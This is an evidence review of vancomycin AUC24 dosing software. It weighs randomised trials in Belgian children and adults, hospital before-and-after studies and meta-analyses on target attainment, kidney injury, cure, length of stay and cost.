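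The conflict of interest matters most when a company chooses what to study and what to compare. A company has good reason to compare a new feature with its own previous version, but little reason to test its product against a competitor's or against a lower trough target. For example, the before-and-after studies of the extra dosing column and the Thomson model came from the company that made both changes. A company can also choose which internal analyses to publish. Hospitals could rely less on company studies by keeping the right to share their de-identified dosing records with independent researchers, who could then repeat the company's analyses and test rival programs on the same patients.

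## What did the randomised trials find?

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive software-guided doses, so differences in illness and kidney function should roughly even out between the groups. Ghent University Hospital in Belgium led two such trials of vancomycin dosing, one in severely ill children and one in adults on ordinary wards. Both tested InsightRX software with the population model by Colin and colleagues. In both trials, more patients reached the target range with the software, but neither trial was large enough to show whether it prevents kidney injury.

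### BENEFICIAL, the trial in children

The BENEFICIAL trial ran on 14 wards at seven Belgian hospitals from December 2020 to December 2023 (De Cock, 2025, *Final Study Report*). The Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre, a public body, funded it, and *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* published the results in 2026. Doctors enrolled 332 children with a suspected or confirmed Gram-positive infection. The analysis covers 314 of them, because 18 families did not give consent after their child had been enrolled.

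The trial enrolled 185 patients from newborn intensive care, 55 from children's intensive care, and 74 from cancer and blood wards. The typical patient was less than a month old and weighed a little over 3 kg. The trial excluded children who had kidney failure or known chronic kidney disease, or who were on dialysis.

In BENEFICIAL's standard group, doctors chose the first dose by weight and adjusted later doses using measured levels. They usually aimed for a trough of 10 to 15 mg/L, or a steady level of 15 to 20 mg/L for children on continuous infusion. In the software group, staff calculated the first dose from weight, age and creatinine, and could depart from the hospital's usual dose by up to 50%. They drew one or two levels soon after that dose and recalculated, aiming for an AUC24 of 400 to 600 on the second day. Because the trial tested these changes together, the effect of the calculated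 first dose can't be separated from that of the early levels.

| Outcome | Standard care | Software | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target, 24 to 48 hours | 53.9% | 71.8% | Odds ratio 2.21 (1.36 to 3.59) |
| On target, 48 to 72 hours | 58.6% | 77.4% | Odds ratio 2.54 (1.52 to 4.26) |
| On target, 72 to 96 hours | 60.5% | 81.9% | Odds ratio 3.18 (1.85 to 5.47) |
| New or worsening kidney injury, or death | 16.9% | 12.4% | Odds ratio 0.67 (0.34 to 1.33) |
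| Death within 30 days | 6 children | 3 children | Odds ratio 0.49 (0.12 to 2.06) |
| Average total dose (mg/kg) | 412 | 325 | 95 lower (18 to 184 lower) |
| Average number of dose changes | 2.8 | 2.2 | Ratio 0.78 (0.63 to 0.97) |
| Average number of vancomycin samples | 4.2 | 4.9 | Ratio 1.15 (0.95 to 1.36) |

The first row shows the main outcome. For every five or six children treated with the software, one extra child was on target. De Cock reports an adjusted gain of 18.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 34.7. That is surprisingly wide, since the raw counts give an interval of about 7 to 28 points. De Cock calculated the interval by resampling the patients 2,000 times and filling in missing values afresh each time, which probably added noise.

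The trial counted a child as on target, whatever their AUC24, if they stopped vancomycin within 48 hours because the infection had cleared. Children who died or stopped because of a side effect counted as off target. Only 12 children stopped early because of a cure, five in the standard group and seven in the software group, so counting them as on target barely affects the comparison.

Jorgensen and colleagues had argued that earlier studies favoured AUC monitoring only because their trough targets were too high. BENEFICIAL is relevant to this dispute because most of the children in its standard group had a lower trough target, 10 to 15 mg/L, and the software still brought more children into range. But the software group also had levels taken earlier and individually calculated first doses, so the difference can't be attributed to AUC monitoring alone.

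#### Which children benefited

With the software, target attainment rose from 54.9% to 77.8% in newborn intensive care, but only from 51.5% to 56.4% on the cancer and blood wards. Children on intermittent doses did better with the software (74.8% on target against 53.3%), but those on continuous infusion did slightly worse (52.4% against 58.8%).

The evidence that these subgroups differ is weak. Only 38 children started on continuous infusion, and the odds ratio for them could be anywhere from 0.22 to 3.15. A rough comparison of the odds ratios for the two infusion methods gives a P value of about 0.10, and the same comparison between newborn intensive care and the cancer wards gives about 0.18. The software may well be equally effective in all of these subgroups.

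De Cock nevertheless recommends routine use for critically ill children on intermittent doses who need longer treatment and have either other risk factors for kidney injury or existing chronic kidney disease. Limiting the advice to intermittent doses is cautious. The trial excluded children with chronic kidney disease, so including them in the recommendation is harder to justify from its results.

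#### Dose and blood samples

The lower average total dose is weaker evidence of a safety gain than it appears, because the averages exaggerate the difference for a typical child. The median total dose was 258 mg/kg with standard care and 241 mg/kg with the software, a difference of only 7%. A minority of children with very large totals must account for much of the gap between the averages.

Repeat treatment may be one reason. In the standard group, 41 children had more than one course of vancomycin, compared with 27 in the software group, although first courses were about the same length in both groups. Fewer repeat courses would be a real benefit of the software if better early dosing prevented relapses, but the difference could also be due to chance.

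The software didn't reduce the number of blood tests children had. Among those whose infection cleared, children in the software group had about one more vancomycin sample each than those in the standard group (4.9 compared with 3.9). De Cock attributes this to the early levels that the protocol required. Staff could have measured vancomycin in blood left over from other tests, but De Cock suspects that busy wards seldom organised this. Children in the standard group who were on intermittent doses had an average of 1.7 mistimed trough samples each, so there were many occasions when more flexible sampling could have helped.

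#### Kidney injury, death and cure

Nineteen children in the software group and 26 in the standard group had kidney injury or died (P = 0.25). Two children in the software group and five in the standard group were counted because they died, so deaths account for up to three of the seven extra cases in the standard group. Some of the children who died may also have had kidney injury.

When De Cock replaced results from children whose treatment departed seriously from the protocol with statistical estimates, the odds ratio for kidney injury fell to 0.53 (0.26 to 1.09). A second definition of kidney injury gave 0.61 (0.30 to 1.24). All of these results point towards fewer injuries with the software, but they aren't independent confirmations because they come from largely the same children. Creatinine was also a weak way to detect kidney injury in this trial, because doctors didn't measure it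 every day in newborns.

Three children developed severe kidney injury, two of them in the software group. One of those two had a trough of 71.8 mg/L on the seventh day of treatment. If that level had persisted, AUC24 would have been above 1,700. The child also had pneumonia and *E. coli* sepsis, needed dialysis and later died. The investigators judged that neither vancomycin nor the dosing method was likely to have caused the event. Even so, vancomycin can still accumulate to dangerous levels when software guides the dosing.

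Infections seemed to clear slightly sooner with the software (hazard ratio 1.26, 0.99 to 1.60), although the median was nine days in both groups. The doctors who judged whether an infection had cleared knew which group each child was in, so this result needs more caution than the AUC24 figures. Length of stay was about the same.

The EU Clinical Trials Register's entry for BENEFICIAL, *A multicentric randomised controlled clinical trial to study the impact of bedside* (2025), lists all 332 participants as adults aged 18 to 64, so people searching the register for trials in children could miss it.

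### The Ghent trial in adults

Several earlier examples came from the error log of the adult trial, which enrolled 155 patients at hospitals in Ghent and Bruges between November 2021 and October 2023. All received vancomycin by continuous infusion, most often for bone and joint infections, and most were on orthopaedic or haematology wards. InsightRX provided its software for free. Results appeared two and a half years after the trial ended, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Impact of Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Vancomycin in Adults* (2026).

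This trial's design isolated the effect of the dose calculation better than BENEFICIAL's did. In both groups, doctors chose the loading dose and first infusion rate by the hospital's usual rules, and staff typically drew the first level after 24 hours. Pharmacists then used the software to adjust the dose in one group, while the other group followed the hospital's adjustment table. Deschepper reports that the median time from sample to dose change was 4.6 hours with the software and 4.7 hours without it, so faster reactions can't explain the results.

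| Outcome | Standard care | Software | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target, 48 to 72 hours | 47.3% | 72.4% | Odds ratio 3.01 (1.50 to 6.05) |
| On target, 72 to 96 hours | 44.6% | 76.3% | Odds ratio 4.48 (2.12 to 9.44) |
| Average share of treatment time on target | 43% | 70% | 27 points higher (16 to 38) |
| New or worsening kidney injury | 7 patients | 7 patients | Odds ratio 0.99 (0.31 to 3.17) |
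| Average number of dose changes | 2.1 | 1.4 | Ratio 0.65 (0.48 to 0.89) |
| Average number of vancomycin samples | 4.9 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.01 (0.79 to 1.27) |
| Average total dose (mg/kg) | 277 | 279 | 2 higher (65 lower to 72 higher) |

The main outcome was whether vancomycin exposure was on target between 48 and 72 hours. Few patients on standard care were underexposed in that period, so the software helped mostly by preventing levels that were too high.

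The total dose was similar in both groups, but first courses were longer in the software group, with a median of 172 hours compared with 130. This suggests a lower daily dose with the software, which fits the AUC24 results.

Each group had seven kidney injuries, but the software group was treated for longer. It also had 28 patients in the highest category for the number of other kidney-damaging drugs, compared with 16 in the standard group. Both differences would tend to raise the software group's risk and could have hidden a benefit. With so few injuries, though, the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

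#### Many controls were aiming outside the range

Ghent's usual target was a steady level of 20 to 25 mg/L for ordinary infections and 25 to 30 mg/L for severe ones. The higher target corresponds to an AUC24 of 600 to 720. A patient kept at the middle of that target, 27.5 mg/L, would have an AUC24 of 660 and would count as a failure in the trial.

This affected 47 of the 78 patients in the standard group. Deschepper split the results by target in an analysis not planned in advance. Patients in the software group had no such target, so it grouped them by the target they would have had under standard care.

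| Target under standard care | Equivalent AUC24 | Standard care, on target | Software, on target | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 mg/L | 480 to 600 | 19 of 31 (61.3%) | 26 of 38 (68.4%) | 1.35 (0.48 to 3.76) |
| 25 to 30 mg/L | 600 to 720 | 16 of 43 (37.2%) | 29 of 38 (76.3%) | 5.56 (2.06 to 15.04) |

Most of the software's advantage came from patients whose doctors would otherwise have aimed too high. Where the usual target matched the AUC24 range, the gain was only 7 percentage points, and the counts are compatible with a range from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 30. The difference between the two rows was borderline significant (P = 0.049).

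Results by hospital show the same pattern. Bruges used only the lower target, and attainment was 73.3% with standard care and 73.7% with the software. In Ghent, the figures were 40.7% and 71.9%. Bruges contributed only 34 patients, so a useful gain there could easily have gone undetected. Orthopaedic patients had one of the largest improvements, from 44.8% with standard care to 80.0% with the software. Doctors had aimed for the higher target in 28 of the 32 orthopaedic patients on standard care.

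The comparison was still realistic, because some hospitals aim that high. The ZAS hospital guide *Dosisaanpassing Vancomycine volgens spiegelbepaling bij continu infuus*, also from Belgium, sets a target of 25 to 30 mg/L and accepts 20 to 25 mg/L for mild infections. A hospital with such a rule could expect the software to bring many more patients into the AUC24 range.

A hospital could probably get much of that improvement by changing the rule. The laboratory guide at AZ Sint-Jan in Bruges, *Vancomycine DAL / Css*, gives a steady-state target of 18 to 25 mg/L, equivalent to an AUC24 of 432 to 600. Staff can follow that target without a model, a licence or extra data entry. The Ghent trial does not show how much the software would add after this change.

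### The same model chose the doses and marked the results

In both trials, staff used the Colin model to choose doses in the software group, and the researchers later used the same model to calculate AUC24 in both groups. This can make the software look better than it is.

Suppose the model estimates a patient's clearance at 3.5 L/h, but the true value is 4.6. The software recommends 1,750 mg a day to reach an AUC24 of 500. If the researchers then calculate the patient's exposure from the same model and the same blood level, they get 500 again and record a success, although the true AUC24 is 380. The model makes errors in the standard group too, but clinicians there didn't choose doses to bring its estimate to 500.

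A new level taken after the dose change largely removes this circularity. In the adult trial, the second level came at about 52 hours if the median delays are added together, which is within the period that the main outcome covered. The researchers also used a flattened prior with a weight of 0.3, so measured levels strongly influenced the result. The problem is greater for patients whose dose stayed the same, because the protocol allowed three to four days before their next level.

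The software group in BENEFICIAL also had more early levels than the standard group, so De Cock recalculated AUC24 without any level from the first six hours. Target attainment fell from 71.8% to 64.9% in the software group and stayed at 53.9% in the standard group. The difference shrank from 18 percentage points to 11 but was still statistically significant (odds ratio 1.66, 1.04 to 2.66).

That drop may be because leaving out the early levels made the AUC24 estimates less accurate and wrongly moved some children out of range, or because it removed some of the built-in agreement between the dose calculation and the result. The true gain could lie between the two figures or somewhat outside them, so 11 points is the safer figure for a hospital to plan around.

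In BENEFICIAL, as in the adult trial, using a prior weight of 0.5 changed the number of patients on target by only one. This suggests that the result depends little on the weight, but both calculations used the same population model. Recalculating AUC24 with a different model would be a stronger test. For adults on continuous infusion, a simpler check would be to count the measured steady-state levels between 16.7 and 25 mg/L, the range that matches an AUC24 of 400 to 600. Deschepper's report includes neither analysis.

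The choice of model also limits how far the adult result applies elsewhere. The researchers picked the Colin model because it was among the best in an earlier test on patients from the same two hospitals. A hospital that accepts its program's default model may see a smaller gain.

De Cock mentions one earlier randomised trial, a small single-centre study of children on continuous infusion, which also found better target attainment with model-based dosing. Its target was an AUC24 of 400 to 800, so a child at 750 would count as a success, even though most of the evidence on kidney injury suggests that exposure is too high.

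### Hardly anyone had MRSA

The US guideline recommends AUC monitoring for serious MRSA infections, but doctors had identified MRSA at the start of treatment in only one of the 314 children and three of the 155 adults. Coagulase-negative staphylococci, which often infect catheters and implants, were far more common, with 66 cases in the children and 38 in the adults. Half of the children and a third of the adults had no documented infection.

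This reflects how hospitals use vancomycin. It doesn't weaken the finding that software can control exposure, because the body clears the drug in the same way whichever bacterium is present. But the trials provide almost no evidence on whether better-controlled exposure cures more MRSA infections.

It is also unclear how much the other patients gained from being in range. The lower bound of 400 is based mainly on *S. aureus*, and De Cock cites evidence that lower exposures may be enough for other Gram-positive infections in children. Some of the children counted as underdosed in BENEFICIAL may therefore have been receiving enough vancomycin.

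### How large would a trial need to be?

BENEFICIAL's planners assumed that the software would cut kidney injury from 16% to 4%, a difference that about 280 children would be enough to detect, even with some mixing between the groups. A cut of three quarters was very optimistic. If the true effect were the one observed, from 16.9% to 12.4%, a trial of that size would have only about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

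The exposure results would also predict a smaller effect. If the injury rate at high exposure is 25%, Aljefri and colleagues' odds ratio implies a rate of about 11% at lower exposure. Moving a quarter of patients from high to lower exposure, roughly what happened in the adult trial, would reduce the injury rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The reduction would be smaller if failing kidneys explain part of the link between high AUC24 and injury.

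A fall from the adult trial's 9% to 6% is therefore a reasonable effect to look for. The usual approximation for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates in the two groups, and the factor 7.85 is chosen to give an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold. With rates of 0.09 and 0.06, n is 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,200 per group. The table applies the same formula to other rates.

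| Kidney injury, standard care and software | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 16% and 4% (BENEFICIAL's planning assumption) | About 200 |
| 20% and 13.3% (a high-risk group) | About 1,000 |
| 16.9% and 12.4% (BENEFICIAL's result, including deaths) | About 1,900 |
| 9% and 6% | About 2,400 |

With 155 patients, the adult trial had roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 6%. At its recruitment rate of about 80 patients a year, enrolling 2,400 would take 30 years, so a trial that size would need many more hospitals.

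Even combined, the two trials don't show whether model-informed dosing reduces kidney injury. Pooling their odds ratios gives 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.33), which is compatible with anything from a reduction of more than half in the odds of injury to an increase of a third. The pooled figure is also crude, because the trials differed in their patients and definitions.

Mixing between the groups would further increase the number of patients needed. Doctors who see software recommendations for some patients may start dosing the others differently. BENEFICIAL's planners eventually allowed for 15% of the standard group to receive software-style dosing and 3.75% of the software group to receive standard dosing. With that much mixing, the trial of 2,400 patients would need about 3,600. After enrolling 299 children, however, the researchers found that only 4% of the standard group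 and 2.3% of the software group had received the other group's dosing. At those rates, the trial would need about 2,700 patients instead of 2,400.

More sensitive measures of kidney damage could make smaller trials informative. In a University of Kentucky trial with 37 participants, listed by Syfrah (2023) and finished in June 2025, researchers measured how fast the kidneys filtered a tracer called iohexol and tested urine for KIM-1, the injury marker from the rat experiments. All participants received doses set by software to reach an AUC24 of about 500, and were randomly assigned to continuous or intermittent dosing. Because software set the doses in both groups, the trial can't show whether software helps, but its results could indicate whether avoiding high peaks protects the kidneys when AUC24 is the same.

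## What do hospital studies show about kidney injury, cure and death?

Studies of hospitals that switched from trough to AUC24 dosing are larger than the two randomised trials, and in most of them fewer patients had kidney injuries after the switch. However, the patients, their other drugs and the attention they received from staff often changed at the same time.

### Three years, three ways of dosing

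Neely, Kato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective Trial on the Use of Trough Concentration versus Area under the Curve*, followed 252 adults. In the first year, the patients' own clinicians aimed for troughs of 10 to 20 mg/L, depending on the infection. The research team then used BestDose, the non-parametric program described earlier, to aim for an AUC24-to-MIC ratio of at least 400 and an AUC24 of no more than 800.

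| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the doses | Patients' clinicians | Research team | Research team |
| Levels used to estimate AUC24 | Troughs | Troughs | Optimally timed |
| Median trough (mg/L) | 14.4 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Troughs above 15 mg/L | 36% | 7% | 6% |
| Kidney injury | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Length of treatment (days) | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Additional blood samples per patient | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

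The fall in kidney injury was statistically significant (P = 0.01), but if enrolment was equal each year, these percentages represent about seven, zero and two patients.

The study was prospective but not randomised. How a patient was dosed depended on the year of admission, so anything else that changed between years could have affected the result. Later patients took vancomycin for three fewer days, which AUC24 dosing is unlikely to explain. They may have been less ill, or the research team may have stopped the drug sooner. Either would lower the injury rate. In the CAMERA2 trial, kidney injury appeared after 4.5 days on average, and by then many of Neely's later patients were close to finishing treatment.

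### Later comparisons with trough dosing

In the most detailed comparison, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham retrospectively studied 300 adults treated in 2021 and 2022 for culture-confirmed Gram-positive infections. Half received doses from a table aimed at troughs of 10 to 20 mg/L. For the other half, staff used InsightRX software with one blood level at a time to aim for an AUC24 of 400 to 600.

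The researchers sorted the patients into five ranks. The best was survival with successful treatment and no kidney injury, followed by success with injury, failure without injury, failure with injury, and death. In the software group, 58.7% of patients reached the best rank, compared with 46.7% in the trough group (P = 0.037). But the main analysis, which used all five ranks, estimated a 54.9% chance that a patient dosed with software did better than one dosed by trough (95% confidence interval 48.9 to 60.9%). The interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference, so this result isn't statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the software improved overall outcomes.

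Knight, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of Acute Kidney Injury Based on Vancomycin Target Trough Attainment Strategy*, studied 3,459 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They compared trough dosing against Bayesian software and against a printed dosing table designed to reach an AUC24 target. They adjusted for age, starting creatinine and admission to intensive care.

*Effects of AUC-Based Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring on AKI Incidence and Drug Utilization* (2025) compares 163 adults dosed by trough at a Seoul hospital with 290 dosed by AUC24 after the hospital switched in 2022. The researchers weighted the patients to make the two groups similar and report an odds ratio of 0.23 (0.09 to 0.59) for kidney injury with AUC24 dosing. That interval is probably too narrow, because the weighting increased the number of injuries from 12 to 28. An interval based on the 12 actual injuries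 would be closer to 0.06 to 0.86. This still favours AUC24 dosing, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Two smaller before-and-after studies had results in the same direction. *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* compares 57 intensive-care patients with 216 earlier ones dosed by trough. MIMS's *AUC-based vancomycin dosing tied to reduced AKI incidence in children* (2026) summarises a study of 288 children, 164 from 2017 to 2019 and 124 from 2020 to 2022. Despite the headline, the difference in AKI incidence between the two periods was not statistically significant.

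#### Newborns in Ankara

The newest study found no sign of fewer kidney injuries with software-guided dosing. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin and amikacin in critically ill neonates* (Kucukyildiz, Kasikci and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 newborns on standard doses with 31 whose doses were guided by InsightRX. Most also received amikacin, another antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. On their starting doses of vancomycin, one of 26 babies in the standard group was on target, compared with five of 30 in the software group (P = 0.068). Nearly all the others were below target.

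The software had little data to work with. Staff typically drew the first level four and a half to five days into courses that lasted about eight, to spare the babies blood loss. Target attainment in newborns was much higher in the BENEFICIAL trial, where staff drew levels soon after the first dose. The Ankara figures also depend heavily on an assumed MIC, because only a minority of babies had a known infection. With an MIC of 0.5 mg/L instead of 1, standard dosing would have had the higher target attainment, 50% compared with 40%.

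The table compares kidney injury across these studies. The odds ratios are unadjusted and calculated from the reported counts, except in the rows for Knight and colleagues and the intensive-care study.

| Study | Trough or standard dosing | AUC24 dosing with software | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, adults | 32.0% | 21.3% | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.97) |
| Knight and colleagues, adults | 32% | 21% | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.89) |
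| Seoul, adults | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.67) |
| Intensive care | 27.8% | 14.0% | 0.43 (0.18 to 0.93) |
| Children | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.34 (0.09 to 1.26) |
| Newborns | 6.9% | 10.0% | 1.50 (0.23 to 9.70) |

### What the meta-analyses add

Aljefri and colleagues could pool only two studies, and found an odds ratio of 0.68 for AUC monitoring. A later meta-analysis of four studies found an odds ratio of 0.54 (0.28 to 1.01) and no significant effect on deaths. The largest meta-analysis, published in 2023, included 57 studies and found an odds ratio of 0.53 (0.32 to 0.89). Its search ended in January 2021, so it includes none of the studies in the table above.

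That meta-analysis also reports kidney injury in 6.2% of patients dosed by AUC24 and 17.0% of those dosed by trough. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 0.32, which exaggerates the benefit because each percentage combines groups from different studies, with different patients and definitions of injury. The odds ratio of 0.53 is more reliable.

The results vary a lot, but many of the studies are small. About 33% of the variation among the six odds ratios in the table is beyond what chance would explain (I²), though six studies are too few to estimate this share precisely.

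Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of them compare one period or dosing service with another, so the same bias could push most of the results in the same direction. Pooling the results narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't remove that bias. Hospitals may also be less likely to publish their results when a switch made no difference, although some do. *Navigating Vancomycin and Acute Kidney Injury*, for instance, reports a fall in kidney injury that was not statistically significant.

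### Is it the target, the measure or the software?

A hospital that adopts AUC24 software usually changes three things at once. It aims for lower exposure, judges exposure by AUC24 instead of the trough, and has a program calculate the dose. A pharmacist can make the first two changes without the software, by lowering the target and calculating AUC24 from two levels with algebra. So the case for the software depends on what it adds to those two changes.

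*Acute Kidney Injury Incidence With Bayesian Dosing Software* (2023) compares two ways of calculating AUC24 in 100 patients at a community hospital who also received piperacillin-tazobactam, an antibiotic often given with vancomycin. Staff used equations with two blood levels for half of the patients and Bayesian software for the other half.

| Comparison | Lower exposure | AUC24 replaces trough | Software added | Kidney injury |
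|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and colleagues, year 1 and later years | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8%, then 0% and 2% |
| Birmingham | Yes | Yes | Yes | 32.0% and 21.3% |
| Seoul | Yes | Yes | No, both groups had it | 5.5% and 1.0% |
| Knight and colleagues, trough and dosing table | Probably | Yes | No | 32% and 22% |
| Knight and colleagues, dosing table and software | Probably not | No | Yes | 22% and 21% |
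| Patients on piperacillin-tazobactam | Unclear | No | Yes | 28% and 12% |

#### Lower doses

Lower doses are the best-supported explanation. In Birmingham, the average starting dose was 18% lower in the software group than in the trough group (21.7 versus 26.6 mg/kg a day). A cut of that size would lower a patient's AUC24 from 650 to about 530. A hospital could make the same cut without the software by rewriting its dosing table.

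In Seoul, the trough group had the old target of 15 to 20 mg/L, and the AUC24 group had a target of about 450 mg·h/L, or more than 500 for severe infections. The average total dose fell by 29%, while the length of treatment did not change significantly. Pharmacists used a dosing program in both periods, so using software can't by itself explain the difference, although the newer program may have been better.

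#### The software itself

In Knight and colleagues' study, patients dosed from the table had almost the same rate of kidney injury as those dosed with software. The unadjusted difference was one percentage point, with an interval from about seven points fewer injuries with software to five points more. This is the strongest evidence here that a simple rule can provide most of the safety benefit. But the study excluded patients who weighed 100 kg or more, had a starting creatinine of at least 2 mg/dL or were on dialysis. A table probably works worst for these patients, so software could still have an advantage in treating them.

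In the piperacillin-tazobactam study, by contrast, fewer patients had kidney injury in the software group (six) than in the equation group (14; P = 0.046). But with only 20 injuries in total, one more in the software group would have raised the P value to about 0.09. The groups also had similar average rises in creatinine and similar need for dialysis, which would be surprising if the software had truly halved kidney damage.

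The software seemed to improve dosing in that study. The first regimen was on target in 46% of patients in the software group and 18% in the equation group, and 98% of levels were usable, compared with 60%. This could lead to fewer kidney injuries. However, the 57-study meta-analysis found that the method of calculating AUC24 did not affect the risk of kidney injury, and Knight and colleagues' comparison of software with a table was almost ten times larger than this study.

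#### The measure

The effect of targeting AUC24 is the hardest to isolate. This would require comparing two groups with similar average exposure, one dosed to a trough of 10 to 15 mg/L and the other to an AUC24 of 400 to 600. None of the comparisons in the table does this.

*In Outpatients Receiving Parenteral Vancomycin* (Shi, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) examined dosing decisions rather than outcomes in 115 adults who received vancomycin outside hospital for at least two weeks. Adjusting the dose by AUC24 or by trough led to different decisions only when the trough was below 12 or above 16 mg/L. It therefore seems uncommon for stable outpatients with similar troughs to have very different AUC24s, as in the first section's example. Shi and colleagues suggest calculating AUC24 only for selected outpatients, which would save work and probably keep most of the benefit.

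### Other reasons for fewer injuries

#### Other drugs and sicker patients

In the intensive-care study, the earlier patients were more likely to receive piperacillin-tazobactam, aminoglycosides (another group of antibiotics that can harm the kidneys), anti-inflammatory painkillers and drugs to raise blood pressure. The groups also differed in age, starting creatinine and length of treatment. The reported odds ratio is not adjusted for any of these differences.

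Suppose kidney injury occurs in 30% of patients who take a certain drug with vancomycin and in 12% of those who don't. If 70% of patients take that drug before the switch and 30% afterwards, the injury rate falls from 24.6% to 17.4% even if vancomycin dosing stays the same. The odds ratio would be 0.65, similar to the results of several of these studies.

Researchers can adjust for drugs they have recorded, as the Seoul team did, but not for changes that nobody recorded, such as doctors giving fluids sooner or stopping vancomycin earlier when cultures are negative.

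#### More attention from pharmacists

New software often arrives with training, a dosing protocol and closer follow-up. In Birmingham, staff drew blood for the first level after 24 hours on average in the software group and 45 hours in the trough group, so some of the benefit may come from noticing high levels about a day earlier. The intensive-care study is more informative about whether the software itself helps, because the first level came after about 27 hours in both groups.

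Pharmacists can improve dosing without using AUC24. *Impact of pharmacist intervention on therapeutic drug monitoring of vancomycin*, a meta-analysis of mostly trough-based studies, found that more levels were on target with pharmacist involvement when the target was 10 to 20 mg/L, but found no significant advantage when it was 15 to 20 mg/L. A fair test of software would therefore give the comparison group the same pharmacists and number of follow-up visits.

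#### Who gets counted

Neely and colleagues and Knight and colleagues included only patients with at least one vancomycin level. That rule can bias a comparison when staff also start drawing levels earlier. For example, a patient who stops vancomycin after 30 hours isn't counted if the first level is a trough before the fourth dose, but is counted, almost certainly without kidney injury, if a level is drawn on the first day. Including such patients would lower the injury rate even if nobody's kidneys fared any better. The Birmingham and Seoul studies avoid most of this problem by requiring about three days of treatment.

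#### Creatinine without injury

All these studies define kidney injury mainly or entirely by creatinine, which can rise even when the kidneys are unharmed. The kidneys filter creatinine from the blood and also secrete some of it into the urine. Piperacillin-tazobactam appears to block part of that secretion, so creatinine may rise slightly while filtration stays the same. A hospital that uses less of this drug could therefore record fewer kidney injuries without preventing any damage. Staff who measure creatinine every day also detect more brief rises than staff who measure it twice a week.

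The severity of the injuries gives some idea of how much harm a switch prevented. These are the counts from Birmingham, with 150 patients in each group:

| Severity of kidney injury | Trough dosing | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (mildest) | 35 | 25 |
| Stage 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Stage 3 (most severe) | 6 | 6 |
| Needed dialysis | 3 | 2 |

All 16 of the avoided injuries were stage 1 or 2. Even mild injury can lengthen a hospital stay, but there was no evidence that software prevented severe kidney failure, though the study was too small to rule out such an effect.

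### Cure and death

AUC24 dosing usually means less vancomycin, so it could in principle cure fewer infections. Neely and colleagues found no difference in efficacy between the years, but only 42% of their patients, or about 106 people across all three years, had a proven infection. The Seoul study did not assess efficacy.

The Birmingham data are the best because every patient had a proven infection and about a third had MRSA. Treatment succeeded in 71.3% of the software group and 68.0% of the trough group. The interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points worse with software to 14 points better. Among patients with bacteria in the blood, the bacteria persisted for an average of 3.5 days with software and 4.0 days without it. These results are mildly reassuring, but software dosing could still be modestly less effective.

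Deaths were slightly more common in the software group than in the trough group, with the numbers discharged alive implying 16 hospital deaths and 13 respectively. Among the Ankara newborns, two died in the software group and four in the standard group. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and none of this evidence is enough to show whether AUC24 dosing changes the risk of death.

### Length of stay and cost

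Patients in Birmingham's software group had a median hospital stay of 10 days, compared with 12 in the trough group. Among those who needed intensive care, the median stay there was 8 days, compared with 14. The researchers linked the shorter hospital stay to fewer kidney injuries, but found no clear link between kidney injury and the shorter time in intensive care. More of the trough group had started vancomycin in intensive care (35% compared with 28%), so that group may have been somewhat sicker. The randomised BENEFICIAL trial found about the same length of stay in both groups.

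Neely and colleagues report that patients with kidney injury stayed in hospital a median of 20 days, compared with 6 days for the others. Sicker patients are more likely both to stay longer and to have kidney injury, and a long stay gives an injury more time to appear, so the difference does not show that preventing an injury would shorten the stay by 14 days.

In Ankara, vancomycin and amikacin treatment took up a smaller share of the hospital stay in the software group. That group stayed in hospital longer (51 days, compared with 33.5), which alone would lower the share. Kucukyildiz and colleagues suggest that the smaller share could reflect better use of antibiotics, but the median length of vancomycin treatment was almost the same in both groups (8.5 days with software and 8 without).

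Evidence on cost is weaker still. Neely and colleagues say their results could lead to substantial savings, and the Seoul researchers argue that AUC24 dosing reduces spending on the drug and on kidney injury, but neither team measured costs. DoseMe's *Meta-analysis supports the cost-effectiveness of Bayesian dosing software* says that Bayesian software offers hospitals the greatest savings. DoseMe sells such software, so a hospital should look for independent figures before relying on this claim.

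The number of kidney injuries that software would prevent depends mostly on how the hospital would dose vancomycin without it. If 1,000 patients a year had the same difference in kidney injury as Birmingham's two groups, software would prevent 107 injuries compared with the old trough dosing. If the hospital instead used a dosing table as good as the one in Knight and colleagues' study, adding software would prevent about 10 injuries, and possibly none. The hospital would still have to pay for the licence, the connection to its records and the training.

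The number of blood tests could raise or lower the cost. Neely's patients needed fewer additional samples after the switch, while Birmingham's software group had more vancomycin levels per course than the trough group (4.5 compared with 3.6). Staff could add 37% of the software group's levels to blood draws that doctors had already ordered, compared with 20% in the trough group, so an extra test didn't always require an extra needle stick.
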